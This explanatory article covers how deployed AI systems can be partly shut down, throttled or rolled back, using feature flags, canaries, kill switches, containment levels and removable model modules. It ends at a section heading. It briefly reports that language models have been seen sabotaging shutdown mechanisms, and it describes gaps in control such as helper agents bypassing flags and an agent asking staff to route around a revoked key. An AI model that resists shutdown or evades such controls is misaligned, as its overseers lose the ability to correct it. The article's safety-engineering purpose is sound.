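# Partial shutdown and rollback of deployed AI systems

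## What does it mean to shut down or roll back part of a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is an AI model that people outside the laboratory use, together with the software, computers and accounts through which it does things for them. In a full shutdown, its operators stop the whole system. In a partial shutdown, they switch off one part, such as the ability to send email, and leave the rest running. In a rollback, they return a part to an earlier version, such as the one that ran last week.

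Engineers have used all of these methods on ordinary websites for years, mostly to get through outages. The methods also interest researchers who worry about losing control of AI systems. These researchers have long wanted systems that accept human correction, a property they call corrigibility, and a switch that temporarily disables one misbehaving function is among the least disruptive forms of correction. Whether it works depends largely on which parts of the system the switch affects.

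### The layers of an AI service

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customer mail. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. The shop's agent can read mail, issue refunds and start subordinate agents to do parts of a job. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken.

The shop's software first matches the sender to a user account, which determines what the agent may do for that person. It then assembles the text that the model will process, in this order: the system prompt, the customer's message, and whatever the agent's memory holds about this customer. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the shop wrote for every conversation, such as a refund limit of 50 euros. The memory is a data store that outlasts any one conversation. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models trained to spot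 forbidden or suspicious content, check the text that goes into the model and the reply that comes out. Serving machines in a data centre run many copies of the model side by side, all with the same weights, the billions of numbers that training produced.

The model then outputs more text, consisting of an apology and a line in a fixed format that requests a refund of 40 euros. The model can do nothing beyond this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, emphasizes this limit. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and an ordinary program carries it out. The program holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys to the shop's mail and payment accounts) and calls the payment tool. The shop can therefore stop refunds by revoking one key, whatever the model writes.

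Subordinate agents complicate this. Suppose the agent starts one helper to query the courier and another to examine the customer's photograph of the kettle. Each helper may have its own credentials and may call further agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes such chains, in which a person delegates to a planning agent, the planner to an executing agent, and the executor to a tool that calls yet another agent. Tallam proposes that every link should hold strictly less authority than the link above it, and that any agent should have only the authority shared by the whole chain. Under that rule, the photograph checker could not issue a refund that its parent could not. Without it, the shop might cut off the parent and leave a helper running with a working key.

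The layers also have different owners. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to customers, and that neither is the user who types the request. In the example, an AI company controls the weights and probably the serving machines, while the shop controls the system prompt, the memory and the payment key. Each can stop the agent from working, but neither can reach everything the agent has started.

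### Stopping the refund agent

On a Tuesday afternoon the shop's staff notice that refunds are going to people who never bought anything.

They could shut down the product fully by stopping every running copy of the agent for every customer. No more wrong refunds would start, but no customer would get an answer either. The shutdown is also incomplete, because a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, as Perez notes. For example, a refund that reached the bank at 13:59 will still go through at 14:05. Such tasks and instructions are part of the in-flight work, which is the conversations, scheduled tasks and subordinate agents that are running when someone uses a switch.

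In a partial shutdown, the staff would remove only the payment key. The agent would still read mail and answer questions about delivery times, and the program would send each refund request to a member of staff. The system's fallback is what it does in place of the missing part. The staff could instead, for example, stop the agent from starting helpers, or suspend refunds only for accounts less than a month old.

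Rollback is the natural choice if the system's operators know what changed. If the trouble began when someone edited the system prompt on Monday evening, they can restore Sunday's prompt. If it began with a new release of the model, they can return to the old one, provided the AI company still serves it. If a fraudster planted false purchase records in the agent's memory, they can restore an earlier copy, though this also erases whatever honest customers have added since.

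None of this brings back the money. For that, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased, such as a charge that reverses a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes listing a compensating action in the agent's configuration in advance for every tool with a reversible effect, so that software can reverse the effect without waiting for a person to file a request. This works for a refund to a card, but it is harder to see what action would compensate for an email that disclosed one customer's address to another.

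Other interventions are too small to count as switching anything off. Tallam lists six things a control program might do with an agent's request besides allowing or denying it: pause the agent, escalate the request to a human, narrow what the agent may do, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an effect that has already happened. Holding the 40 euros until the courier confirms the damage is a deferral. That deferral might have been enough to handle most of the afternoon's trouble if the shop had built it beforehand.

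### Full or partial at which level?

Whether a shutdown is full or partial depends on which system is being considered. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent with a tool for issuing refunds. Revoking the payment key shuts down the refund tool fully but the agent only partially. Stopping the agent shuts down that product fully, but it is only a partial shutdown for the shop, which may run a second agent that writes product descriptions. Either change has little effect on the AI company, whose model may serve thousands of other businesses.

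For whole models too, "full shutdown" means little unless it is clear whether the term covers one model, one product or one company. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026, the shutdown was full for those two models but partial for the company. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had to define "full shutdown" before it could require developers to be capable of one, according to Perez.

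### The engineers' vocabulary

Software teams had names for most of these controls before anyone applied them to language models. A feature flag is a setting that a program reads while it runs and that turns a function on or off. *Feature Flag* (2010) describes the basic form, in which the running application checks a configuration file to decide whether to show a feature. In the refund agent, the flag could be a single test in the program that passes the request to the payment tool if the flag is on and to staff if it is off. Both branches are already installed, so changing the flag needs no new code. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) sorts flags by purpose, such as hiding unfinished work or running experiments. The flags that matter for partial shutdown let operators disable a function quickly or control which users get it. The technique is routine. *Automating Feature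 Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that engineers at the delivery company DoorDash maintain more than 56,000 flags across 623 code repositories.

A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, defines it as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of the change together with an evaluation of the result. The shop might give Monday's new system prompt to 1% of its customers, compare their refunds with everyone else's, and restore the old prompt if the two diverge.

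A circuit breaker is software that sits between a program and a component that may fail, counts the failures, and blocks further calls automatically when there are too many. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), which credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea, gives an example that trips after five failures. The breaker then returns an error immediately instead of making the call. After an interval it lets a single trial call through, and it resets if that call succeeds. This simple breaker would not have helped the shop on Tuesday, because the payment system treats a refund to the wrong person as a successful call. Breakers for agents therefore have to monitor more than failed calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions spent budgets, bursts of attempts to act outside the agent's permitted scope, and unusual behaviour.

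The term "circuit breaker" also has an unrelated meaning. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a method of training language models. The method changes a model's weights so that beginning a harmful answer disrupts the model's internal representations and the answer breaks down. It gives an operator nothing to trip or reset. From here on, "circuit breaker" refers to the software kind.

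A kill switch is a control for quickly disabling all or part of a system in an emergency. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, trace the idea to industrial emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, both of which halt the whole machine. Web engineers use the term more loosely. Hodgson describes kill switches that turn off nonessential features, such as a panel of recommendations, when a site is under heavy load.

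A switch flipped in one place has to take effect on thousands of machines. The control plane is the set of systems that carry settings and commands to the machines that serve users. Flags, breakers that suspend whole classes of agents, and most kill switches depend on it.

Last, a safe state is a condition in which a stopped or restricted system does no further harm. The idea is familiar from chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was containing, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act borrows the phrase, requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state", though Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what would count as one. For the refund agent, a safe state is presumably one in which no payment is half recorded and no customer holds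 a written promise of money that nobody will send, and simply cutting the power doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Corrigibility, and why shutdown is the test

All of these are things people do to a system, whereas corrigibility is a property of the system itself. A corrigible system accepts correction, change or shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not work against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, which has four parts. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

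Developers need to be able to shut down or roll back part of a deployed system because they do not get everything right before release. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the example of a model whose goal is to write answers that users approve of, but which starts flattering them after deployment. A model with the right goal can also generalise wrongly from its training examples, or the developers may change their minds about what they want.

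Shutdown became the standard test because it is a crude correction and the easiest to express mathematically. Someone either presses a button or doesn't, and the agent either stops or doesn't. It also shows the central difficulty, which is that an agent single-mindedly pursuing almost any goal will achieve more by staying on, so it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. Soares and colleagues meant the button as a small model of the larger problem and did not expect anyone to fit real agents with one. None of the designs they examined met all of their requirements. They also found that "shut down" is hard to define for a capable agent. One that has begun to construct a building could drop control of the heavy machinery at once, with people standing nearby, or stay partly active for days to take the structure down. In 2015 an agent that would disable its own off switch was hypothetical.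 Experimenters have since observed language models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in tests that Perez reviews.

It helps to separate the mechanics of stopping a system from its incentive to resist, as the forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* does. A system may be hard to turn off because it acts too fast, runs in too many places or has too many people depending on it, even if it does not resist. Conversely, revoking the payment key works on the refund agent whether or not the agent is corrigible. This achieves only a fraction of the first part of the definition of corrigibility, and it does not prevent deception or make the helpers obey. After a partial shutdown, the corrected system is still running, so an agent that has lost its payment key but kept its mailbox could write to the accounts department and ask a person to send the money.

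Anyone choosing between a partial and a full shutdown has to compare them on reliability, auditability and side effects. A reliable shutdown stops what its operators meant to stop, on every copy and in time, and keeps it off until they restore it. An auditable shutdown leaves enough evidence for someone other than the operator to establish what was ordered off, when and by whom, and whether it actually stopped. Side effects are whatever else changes. A full shutdown of a customer service agent might leave customers waiting three days for a reply, while a partial one that keeps the agent running might leave staff with four hundred refund requests in their queue.

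## Which parts of an AI service can be switched off separately, and how?

The shop and the AI company that supplies its model have at least eight ways to limit or stop the refund agent, ranging from ending one conversation to stopping the model for every business that uses it. The table lists them in order for Tuesday's wrong refunds. The timings are inferred from how each control works, not measured.

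| Control | Layer that enforces it | Who holds it | When it takes effect | What keeps running | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | The shop's software | The shop | At the agent's next step | All other conversations, and perhaps this one's helpers | The customer writes to staff |
| Revoke a key or tool | The payment system, or the program that carries out tool calls | The shop | At the next refund attempt | Reading and answering mail | Staff make the refunds |
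| Lower a rate limit | The AI company's entry point, or the shop's tool program | Either | At the first request over the limit | Everything, more slowly | Requests wait in a queue |
| Block a user group or region | Account checks | Either | At the next account check | Service for everyone else | Staff answer the blocked customers |
| Disable a feature or a use | A feature flag, or the AI company's terms of use | Either | At the next reading of the flag; for a banned use, when someone notices a breach | Other features and uses | The agent drafts refunds for a person to approve |
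| Block a capability | A classifier on the model's input and output | Usually the AI company | At the next message it checks | Whatever the classifier lets through | A refusal, or a weaker model |
| Withdraw a model version | The serving machines | The AI company | At once in an emergency, after notice in a routine retirement | Other models, and the shop's own software | An older model or a competitor's |
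| Stop the whole service | The serving machines or their power supply | The AI company | At once for new requests | Payments and emails already sent | Staff answer all the mail |

Revoking the payment key is probably the best of the narrow options here, because the payment system will reject the old key even if a helper still holds a copy. The agent still has to handle the loss of access, though. AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk by the engineer Sachin Gupta, includes a mock-up in which an operator turns off email sending mid-conversation. The agent tells the user that it can't send email right now and offers to draft the message for the user to copy.

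Lowering a rate limit slows the damage without stopping it. Model providers already limit request rates for billing and to prevent abuse. Ansari reports that Anthropic allows its lowest customer tier 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000, so a provider can reduce a customer's use by changing one number. This kind of limit suits the shop poorly, because at 50 requests a minute, an agent that asks for a 40-euro refund each time could still give away 2,000 euros a minute. A cap on refunds, say ten an hour, would limit the loss to 400 euros an hour, and the shop could enforce it in the program that calls the payment tool.

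Regional blocks can restrict who may use a model or where it runs. According to Ansari, OpenAI offers free access only in countries on a supported list. Anthropic has a setting that keeps processing inside the United States, but it doesn't restrict who may use the model.

Gupta proposes separate feature flags for the system prompt, each tool, the choice of model, the memory and the agent's autonomy, plus a kill switch for the whole agent. The autonomy flag has three settings: the agent recommends an action, prepares it and waits for a person to click, or carries it out alone. On Tuesday, moving the refund agent from the third setting to the second would have kept most of its usefulness, though a person would have had to click to approve each refund. The memory flag can stop new entries while the agent goes on reading old ones, which would help if a fraudster were planting false purchase records.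 Banning a use, such as medical advice, is slower and less certain because no single piece of software corresponds to it. The AI company has to write the ban into its terms and then find out who is breaking them.

Capabilities are harder still to isolate. The refund tool is a separate program, but a model's knowledge of virology is mixed into the same weights as its other knowledge. AI companies therefore usually use a separate safety classifier to detect requests that use a capability, then refuse or divert them. Anthropic, for example, diverts such requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. The original model still has the capability, so any request the classifier misses gets a full-strength answer.

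Withdrawing a model version affects every business that relies on it, and each can carry on only if it has prepared a substitute. Gupta recommends a flag that selects the model for each request, so an operator can change models during an incident without writing new code.

### From the 2023 toolkit to graduated containment

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed controls of this kind as a safety measure for advanced AI, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They worried that tests before release would miss some dangers, and that a model could become more dangerous afterwards as people connected it to new tools. They sorted the responses into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often anyone can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown.

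Some of their entries are finer-grained than anything in the table. A developer could shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) or reset a session after a fixed number of prompts. It could also stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data). Shutdown can range from taking a model off the market to cutting the power to its part of the data centre or destroying the model. If nobody can tell whether the previous version has the same fault, the developer may have to withdraw that one too.

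O'Brien and colleagues saw a need for many options because they expected companies to hesitate before shutting down a model that many customers depended on. They thought smaller corrections would make it easier to act early, as a precaution. Operators could trigger them by hand, or software could do it automatically where a failure would spread too fast for people to respond.

Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate the choice between restricting a model for most customers and withdrawing it from everyone. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some users use the agents to cause political instability and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In the second, the weights of another developer's model leak, and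 attackers use that model to write prompts that defeat the company's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone.

The second scenario shows a weakness of most partial controls. They need a boundary between what stays on and what goes off, and an attacker who can cross it can use whatever was left on. The boundary may also be in the wrong place. For example, an AI company can identify the shop that pays it much more easily than it can identify the shop's customers.

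*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Barclays employees, covers what an operator can do to a single agent in the middle of its work, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mostly considered what a developer can do to a model. It proposes four levels of containment short of termination. In its example, stopping a trading agent abruptly can leave the bank with half of a hedged position.

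At the first level, the agent keeps running, but the operator collects more data about it and a person approves its risky decisions. At the second level, it can finish its current task but can't plan a new one until someone has reviewed it. The third level removes some of its tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database. The fourth moves it into an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake results. Some levels suit a given fault better than others. If the refund agent were paying a fraudster, the second level would let it finish. The fourth would stop the payments, but the shop would also have to disconnect real customers from the agent, or the agent would tell them their money was on its way.

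Wang and colleagues use a score called the Agency-Risk Index to help determine how quickly an agent moves up the levels. An agent gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, and the index is the total divided by 36. An agent that scores 2 on everything gets 24/36, or 0.67, which puts it in the third of four tiers. Agents in higher tiers face stronger containment for the same violation.

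The evidence for this design is thin. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, and language models also produced the logs and judged the results. The system detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts while they were happening, compared with 12% and 2% for the two alternatives they tried. The main reason to prefer containment to termination is that contained agents might go on doing useful work, but the study did not measure whether they did.

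By 2026, international guidance on agents included the graduated approach. The guidance recommends that developers let operators throttle, pause and isolate an agent as well as terminate it, and redirect it without abandoning the whole job. It also recommends placing these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them.

Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms includes an off-switch, which consists of a series of powers: to limit a customer's rate of use, to suspend that customer, to retire a model version, and to terminate the platform in a catastrophe. After examining the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Ansari rates the off-switch "currently deployable", the highest of four grades. This grade means only that at least one major provider has the commercial machinery in production, and Ansari finds that all four providers have only part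 of the off-switch. The grade also assumes that the company serving the model cooperates and that the adversary is an ordinary user. Ansari rates the off-switch as inadequate against a skilled adversary who can fine-tune the model, though controls that sit outside the model may work better.

### Conversations and helpers that are already running

Switching off a feature can stop it for new customers but leave it running for everyone already connected. For example, if a shop controls refunds with a feature flag and its software reads the flag only when a conversation begins, turning the flag off won't stop refunds in conversations already under way.

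1. At 14:00 a customer opens a conversation. The software finds the flag on, so it includes the refund tool in the list of tools that it gives the model.
2. At 14:02 the agent starts a helper to deal with a second order, and passes on the same list.
3. At 14:05 a member of staff turns the flag off. The dashboard now shows that refunds are off.
4. At 14:06 another customer writes in. The software reads the flag again, and this conversation gets no refund tool.
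5. At 14:10 the model in the first conversation requests a refund. Nothing has told the software to look at the flag again, so it makes the payment. A minute later the helper does the same.

Wang and colleagues describe the same fault in ordinary permission systems, which often set an account's permissions at the start of a session. This is tolerable for a person who logs in for twenty minutes to do one job, but an agent may run for days, change its plan and start helpers that nobody foresaw.

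To fix this, the program that holds the payment key should read the flag immediately before it carries out each refund, regardless of which tools are listed in the model's context. The 14:10 request would then fail, and the software could return the reason to the model so that the model doesn't keep trying. The software should reread flags for the prompt or the choice of model at every turn of the conversation. For a scheduled task, it should check the flag both when somebody schedules the task and when the task runs.

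If the agent can start a helper that calls the payment system directly, the helper may bypass the flags that restrict its parent. AI Engineer therefore recommends sending every helper's model and tool calls through the same checking program as the parent's. Wang and colleagues also keep a graph of which agent started which, so that when an operator takes a permission from the parent, the software can take it from the helpers too. Tallam's rule that a helper never has more authority than its parent limits helpers from the start, but it covers later changes only if the software recalculates the helper's authority after the parent loses some.

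Even a well-placed check takes effect only when the agent next requests a tool or another model turn. It doesn't interrupt a database job that is already running or recall a payment order that has already gone out.

Gupta's talk includes a simulation of a runaway group of agents. An alert arrives after 15 seconds, an operator uses the kill switch at 22 seconds, the running processes detect it at 26, and costs level off at 30. These numbers are illustrative, and it is optimistic to assume that an operator will respond within seven seconds of an alert. In the case behind the simulation, by Gupta's account, two agents in a group of four kept each other busy for eleven days and ran up $47,000 in charges before a billing threshold revealed the problem. For real services, Gupta suggests aiming to stop an agent within five minutes, which seems more realistic. At the rate worked out above, five minutes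 of the refund agent would cost the shop 10,000 euros, so it would still want a cap on refunds.

### Removing a capability from the weights

A classifier leaves the capability in the model. The usual methods for removing it, known as unlearning, adjust the existing weights until the model performs badly on the unwanted subject, but further training often brings the knowledge back. Several recent papers describe attempts to store the knowledge in a part of the network that an operator can detach.

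Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build the detachable parts in from the start of training. Each layer of their model has a large core and several small modules, one per sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from only some of these batches. When the model is in use, the output of each such layer is a sum:

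output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each module's m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The AI company can set the virology module's m to 0 for one customer and 1 for another, using the same weights for both. This is a much more literal partial shutdown than a classifier provides. The refund agent doesn't need virology, so the company could keep that module permanently off for the shop.

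A model can keep some ability in a subject after the module for that subject is switched off. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of ordinary training that would make a standard model equally good at predicting text on a given subject. In a small experiment with children's stories, story types with their module on averaged 0.95, while a typical one with its module off scored 0.61. A model that had never seen that type of story scored 0.65, so most of the remaining ability was presumably general skill with stories and English. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), trained on more realistic material, the gap between subjects left on and subjects switched off grew with model size. The modular model stayed close to one trained without the sensitive text, even after an attempt to retrain the missing subject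 with about half a million tokens, or word fragments. That is a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the capability.

This method requires a new training run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from finished models instead. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks (experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They add eight experts per layer and continue training so that text on a hazardous subject changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the old ones. Then they remove the new experts and apply a light round of unlearning to what is left.

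On the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the added experts lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, and more than half of that loss came from biology and health questions, which made up 15% of the test. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the hazardous-biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the unlearning step brought it down to 29.6%, so the experts held much less of the hazardous knowledge than the Qwen figures suggest.

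Jin and colleagues also tested whether the removal survives further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3.5, the best competing method's score went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%, while their method's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But they put the removable experts back for the fine-tuning, so that those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge, and cut them out again afterwards. Someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts, so the comparison doesn't establish what that person could recover by retraining it.

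Both methods grew out of gradient routing, a technique for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that an early version of the technique wasted much of the computing power used for training, and proposed a more efficient variant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

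Roland and colleagues have not yet tried their method at the scale of the leading models or in a commercial service, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that some capabilities may overlap too much to separate. That seems likely for the refund agent's fault, since a model that can no longer write a fraudulent refund request presumably can't write an honest one either. Detachable modules are more promising for specialised knowledge that most customers never use.

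### Copies that anyone can download

Every control in the table acts through something the shop or the AI company runs, such as an account check, a classifier or a serving machine. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a private computer without any of those. The developer has no account to suspend, and the computer's owner can leave out the classifier. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working. A cloud company that hosts one of those copies can still cut off access, but only for its own customers.

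For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their toolkit, calling the restrictions largely unenforceable there. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise judge that preventing the use of weights becomes very hard once they are public. They list two inventions that might preserve some control: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous capabilities. They give both their lowest readiness grade, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. A developer can still remove a capability before publishing the weights, as Jin and colleagues propose, but this doesn't change versions people have already downloaded.

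## How do feature flags, canary releases and circuit breakers limit damage?

Operators who control the software around a model still have to stop a fault before it does much harm. A rough formula for the damage from a bad change is:

damage = requests per minute × share of requests that get the change × fraction of those that go wrong × minutes until it stops

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 20 requests a minute, a new system prompt makes 5% of them go wrong, and the staff take an hour to stop it. The shop pays 60 wrong refunds. A canary release to 10% of customers would cut that to 6. Without the canary, a circuit breaker or feature flag that stopped refunds after three minutes would cut it to 3. But a canary release may also make the staff much slower to notice the problem, because a tenth as many customers on the new prompt means a tenth as many complaints.

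### How a flag reaches a running program

How quickly a feature flag takes effect depends on how its value reaches the program, and Hodgson describes several methods. Changing a value written into the code requires a new release. Changing one that the program reads from the command line at startup requires restarting every copy. If the value is in a central database, operators can change it while the program runs, usually through a web page. The most elaborate option is a special-purpose store such as etcd or Consul, which notifies every connected machine when a value changes.

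Only the last two routes are quick enough for an emergency. Hodgson still prefers the slower ones where a flag allows them, because a value stored with the code goes through the same tests as the code, and anyone can look up what it was in an earlier release.

Features are harder to turn off in phone apps. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* recommends that an app periodically download a file from a server that turns its features on or off. Without this file, Google would have to publish a new version of the app and update it on every user's phone. A phone that is offline presumably keeps the old setting until it reconnects.

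Most flags are temporary. Hodgson says a release flag, which hides unfinished work, should be removed within a week or two, whereas an emergency switch may stay for years. One online retailer that Hodgson advised kept switches for many non-critical parts of its purchasing process and used them just before popular products went on sale. Google built similar switches, which its engineers named "Make-children-cry switches", into a site that let children follow Santa Claus on Christmas Eve.

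A permanent switch deserves more careful code than a temporary one. Hodgson advises separating the rule that decides whether a feature is on from the code that depends on it. In the refund agent, one central function could decide whether to allow a refund. The staff could then change the rule from "everyone" to "accounts more than a month old" without searching for every line of code that issues a refund.

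Flags that nobody removes make the software harder to test. Each flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten flags give 1,024. Hodgson thinks teams can skip most of these because most flags don't interact. He recommends testing the settings the team is about to use, and then the same settings with the new flags off. For a partial shutdown the second test matters more, since it covers the state the service will be in after someone turns those flags off. Hodgson cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in an accident caused partly by badly managed flags.

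Some teams give each flag an expiry date or schedule its removal when they create it. Both practices are sensible for release flags, but they are dangerous for emergency switches, which look useless until someone needs them. A company with tens of thousands of flags, such as DoorDash, probably needs labels to tell the two kinds apart.

### Canary groups and control groups

A canary release needs a control group that stays on the old version for comparison. Google's canary guide gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Engineers who separate the errors by version see a 20% error rate in the canary group and almost no errors in the control group.

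Engineers should run the old and new versions at the same time. If they instead replace the old version entirely and compare the service before and after, the results may reflect a difference in timing, such as a weekend versus a Monday. Google suggests using at most a dozen measures, chosen for how directly they reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it often rises harmlessly, and after enough false alarms operators ignore the canary or switch it off.

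How long a canary should run depends on what is being measured. A canary run at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load. A 30-minute canary judged by errors over the past hour can fail because of errors that occurred before it began. Google therefore recommends running canaries in stages. Engineers start with a small group of users and look for unmistakable signs such as crashes, then include more users in later stages to detect subtler problems. Google's flag systems usually release a change to between 1% and 10% of users before expanding it further.

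Google says a canary for long jobs, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one job. By that rule, an agent that spends three days on a task needs a canary of at least three days. The canary and control groups may also share data. If the refund agent with the new prompt saves false notes about a customer, and the old version reads them the next day, both groups perform worse and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends checking the service against fixed targets as well as against the control group.

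Engineers can test the new version without exposing users to it by copying real requests to it and discarding its responses. If it is an agent, they would also have to discard its tool calls without running them. Otherwise, a shop testing a refund agent, for example, would pay every refund twice. But the agent then gets no results from its actions, so the test provides little evidence about how it would handle the later steps of a task.

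### One fault in a thousand, one in a million

Suppose an AI service gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version. If each request independently has a probability p of triggering a fault, the chance that the fault appears at least once that day is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

| Fault rate | Expected faults in a one-day canary | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
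| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

A fault that affects one request in a thousand is almost certain to appear during the canary release, but one that affects one in a million probably won't, even though it will occur about once a day after full release. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault even once, the company would need to run the canary for 300 days, or about three million requests.

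These odds also assume that someone recognises the fault on sight. If engineers only count errors, and 1% of requests fail anyway for unrelated reasons, they should expect about 100 errors in 10,000 requests, give or take 10. A fault affecting one request in a thousand would raise the count to about 110, which is within the usual variation.

The assumption of independence is optimistic too. Hodgson's canary assigns a fixed 1% of users to the new version, and those users send the same kinds of request every day. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) gives the example of a fault that affects only users with an apostrophe in their names. If a fault affects a single user, there is a 99% chance that this user is outside the canary group, and waiting longer won't help. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for the fault deliberately and may only begin once everyone has the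 new version.

How much a rare fault matters depends on the harm it does. A shop can ignore one wrong refund of 40 euros per million requests. But if one answer in a million gives somebody working instructions for a weapon, or encourages a suicidal person, the canary only delays the harm until after the full release. Google's calculation has the same limit, since it covers only a service's availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks. A successful canary is therefore good evidence against common faults but almost no evidence against rare, severe ones. Developers have to search for those deliberately, for example by having testers attack the model before release, and they need a switch that still works months later.

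### Rolling back automatically

Hilton, a Google engineer, advises teams whose canary fails to return to the old version first and investigate afterwards, rather than try to repair the new version immediately. Programmers write repairs under pressure during an outage, and at Google these have often failed or made things worse. Teams there treat rollbacks as normal, and Hilton suggests that teams do one for practice if they haven't done any for a few weeks.

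Rollback gets harder when the new version changes the format of stored data, because the old version may not be able to read it. Hilton's solution is an intermediate release that behaves like the old version but can handle both formats. Engineers install this release first, then change the data, then release the new features. If the features fail, engineers can return to the intermediate release without changing the data again.

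*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, adds that engineers should identify a "big red button" before any risky change: a simple action that reverts the change or shuts down whatever it started. One Google engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer that was sending out a change. The paper also recommends a canary for every change, including those that seem harmless. Google's engineers were fairly sure that a new caching setting for YouTube was safe, but it disabled the site for 13 minutes.

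Software can also decide when to roll back. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes a system at the internet company Cloudflare that monitors measures chosen by each engineering team. A team might require that server errors stay below 0.1% of requests over ten minutes. If errors rise where the new code is running, the system restores the old code, often before anyone knows which service broke. Engineers test the system on data from past incidents to see how quickly it would have reacted.

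The best numbers on such systems come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where engineers start more than 300 deployments a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that collects signs of trouble from the whole cloud, identifies the recent change that probably caused them, and stops it from spreading further. Over eight months, the system caught 155 critical failures in the software on machines that host customers' programs, and no bad change to that host software caused a major outage. 92.4% of the system's alarms were correct, which implies about 13 false alarms.

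Li and colleagues report that Gandalf missed two faults and raised two false alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. They give a precision of 94.9% and a recall (the share of bad changes caught) of 99.8%, but these figures are inconsistent. Two false alarms at that precision imply about 37 correct ones, and catching 37 bad changes while missing two is a recall of 95%. The 99.8% figure probably includes harmless deployments as successes. Even 95% is impressive, though Gandalf was looking for crashes, failed calls and similar faults that computers record automatically.

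Gandalf runs a fast check on the hour before and after a change reaches each machine, and a slower check over 30 days. Most catastrophic faults appear within the hour, but Li and colleagues describe one that took more than 32 hours to detect because it affected only a few machines at a time.

### The three states of a circuit breaker

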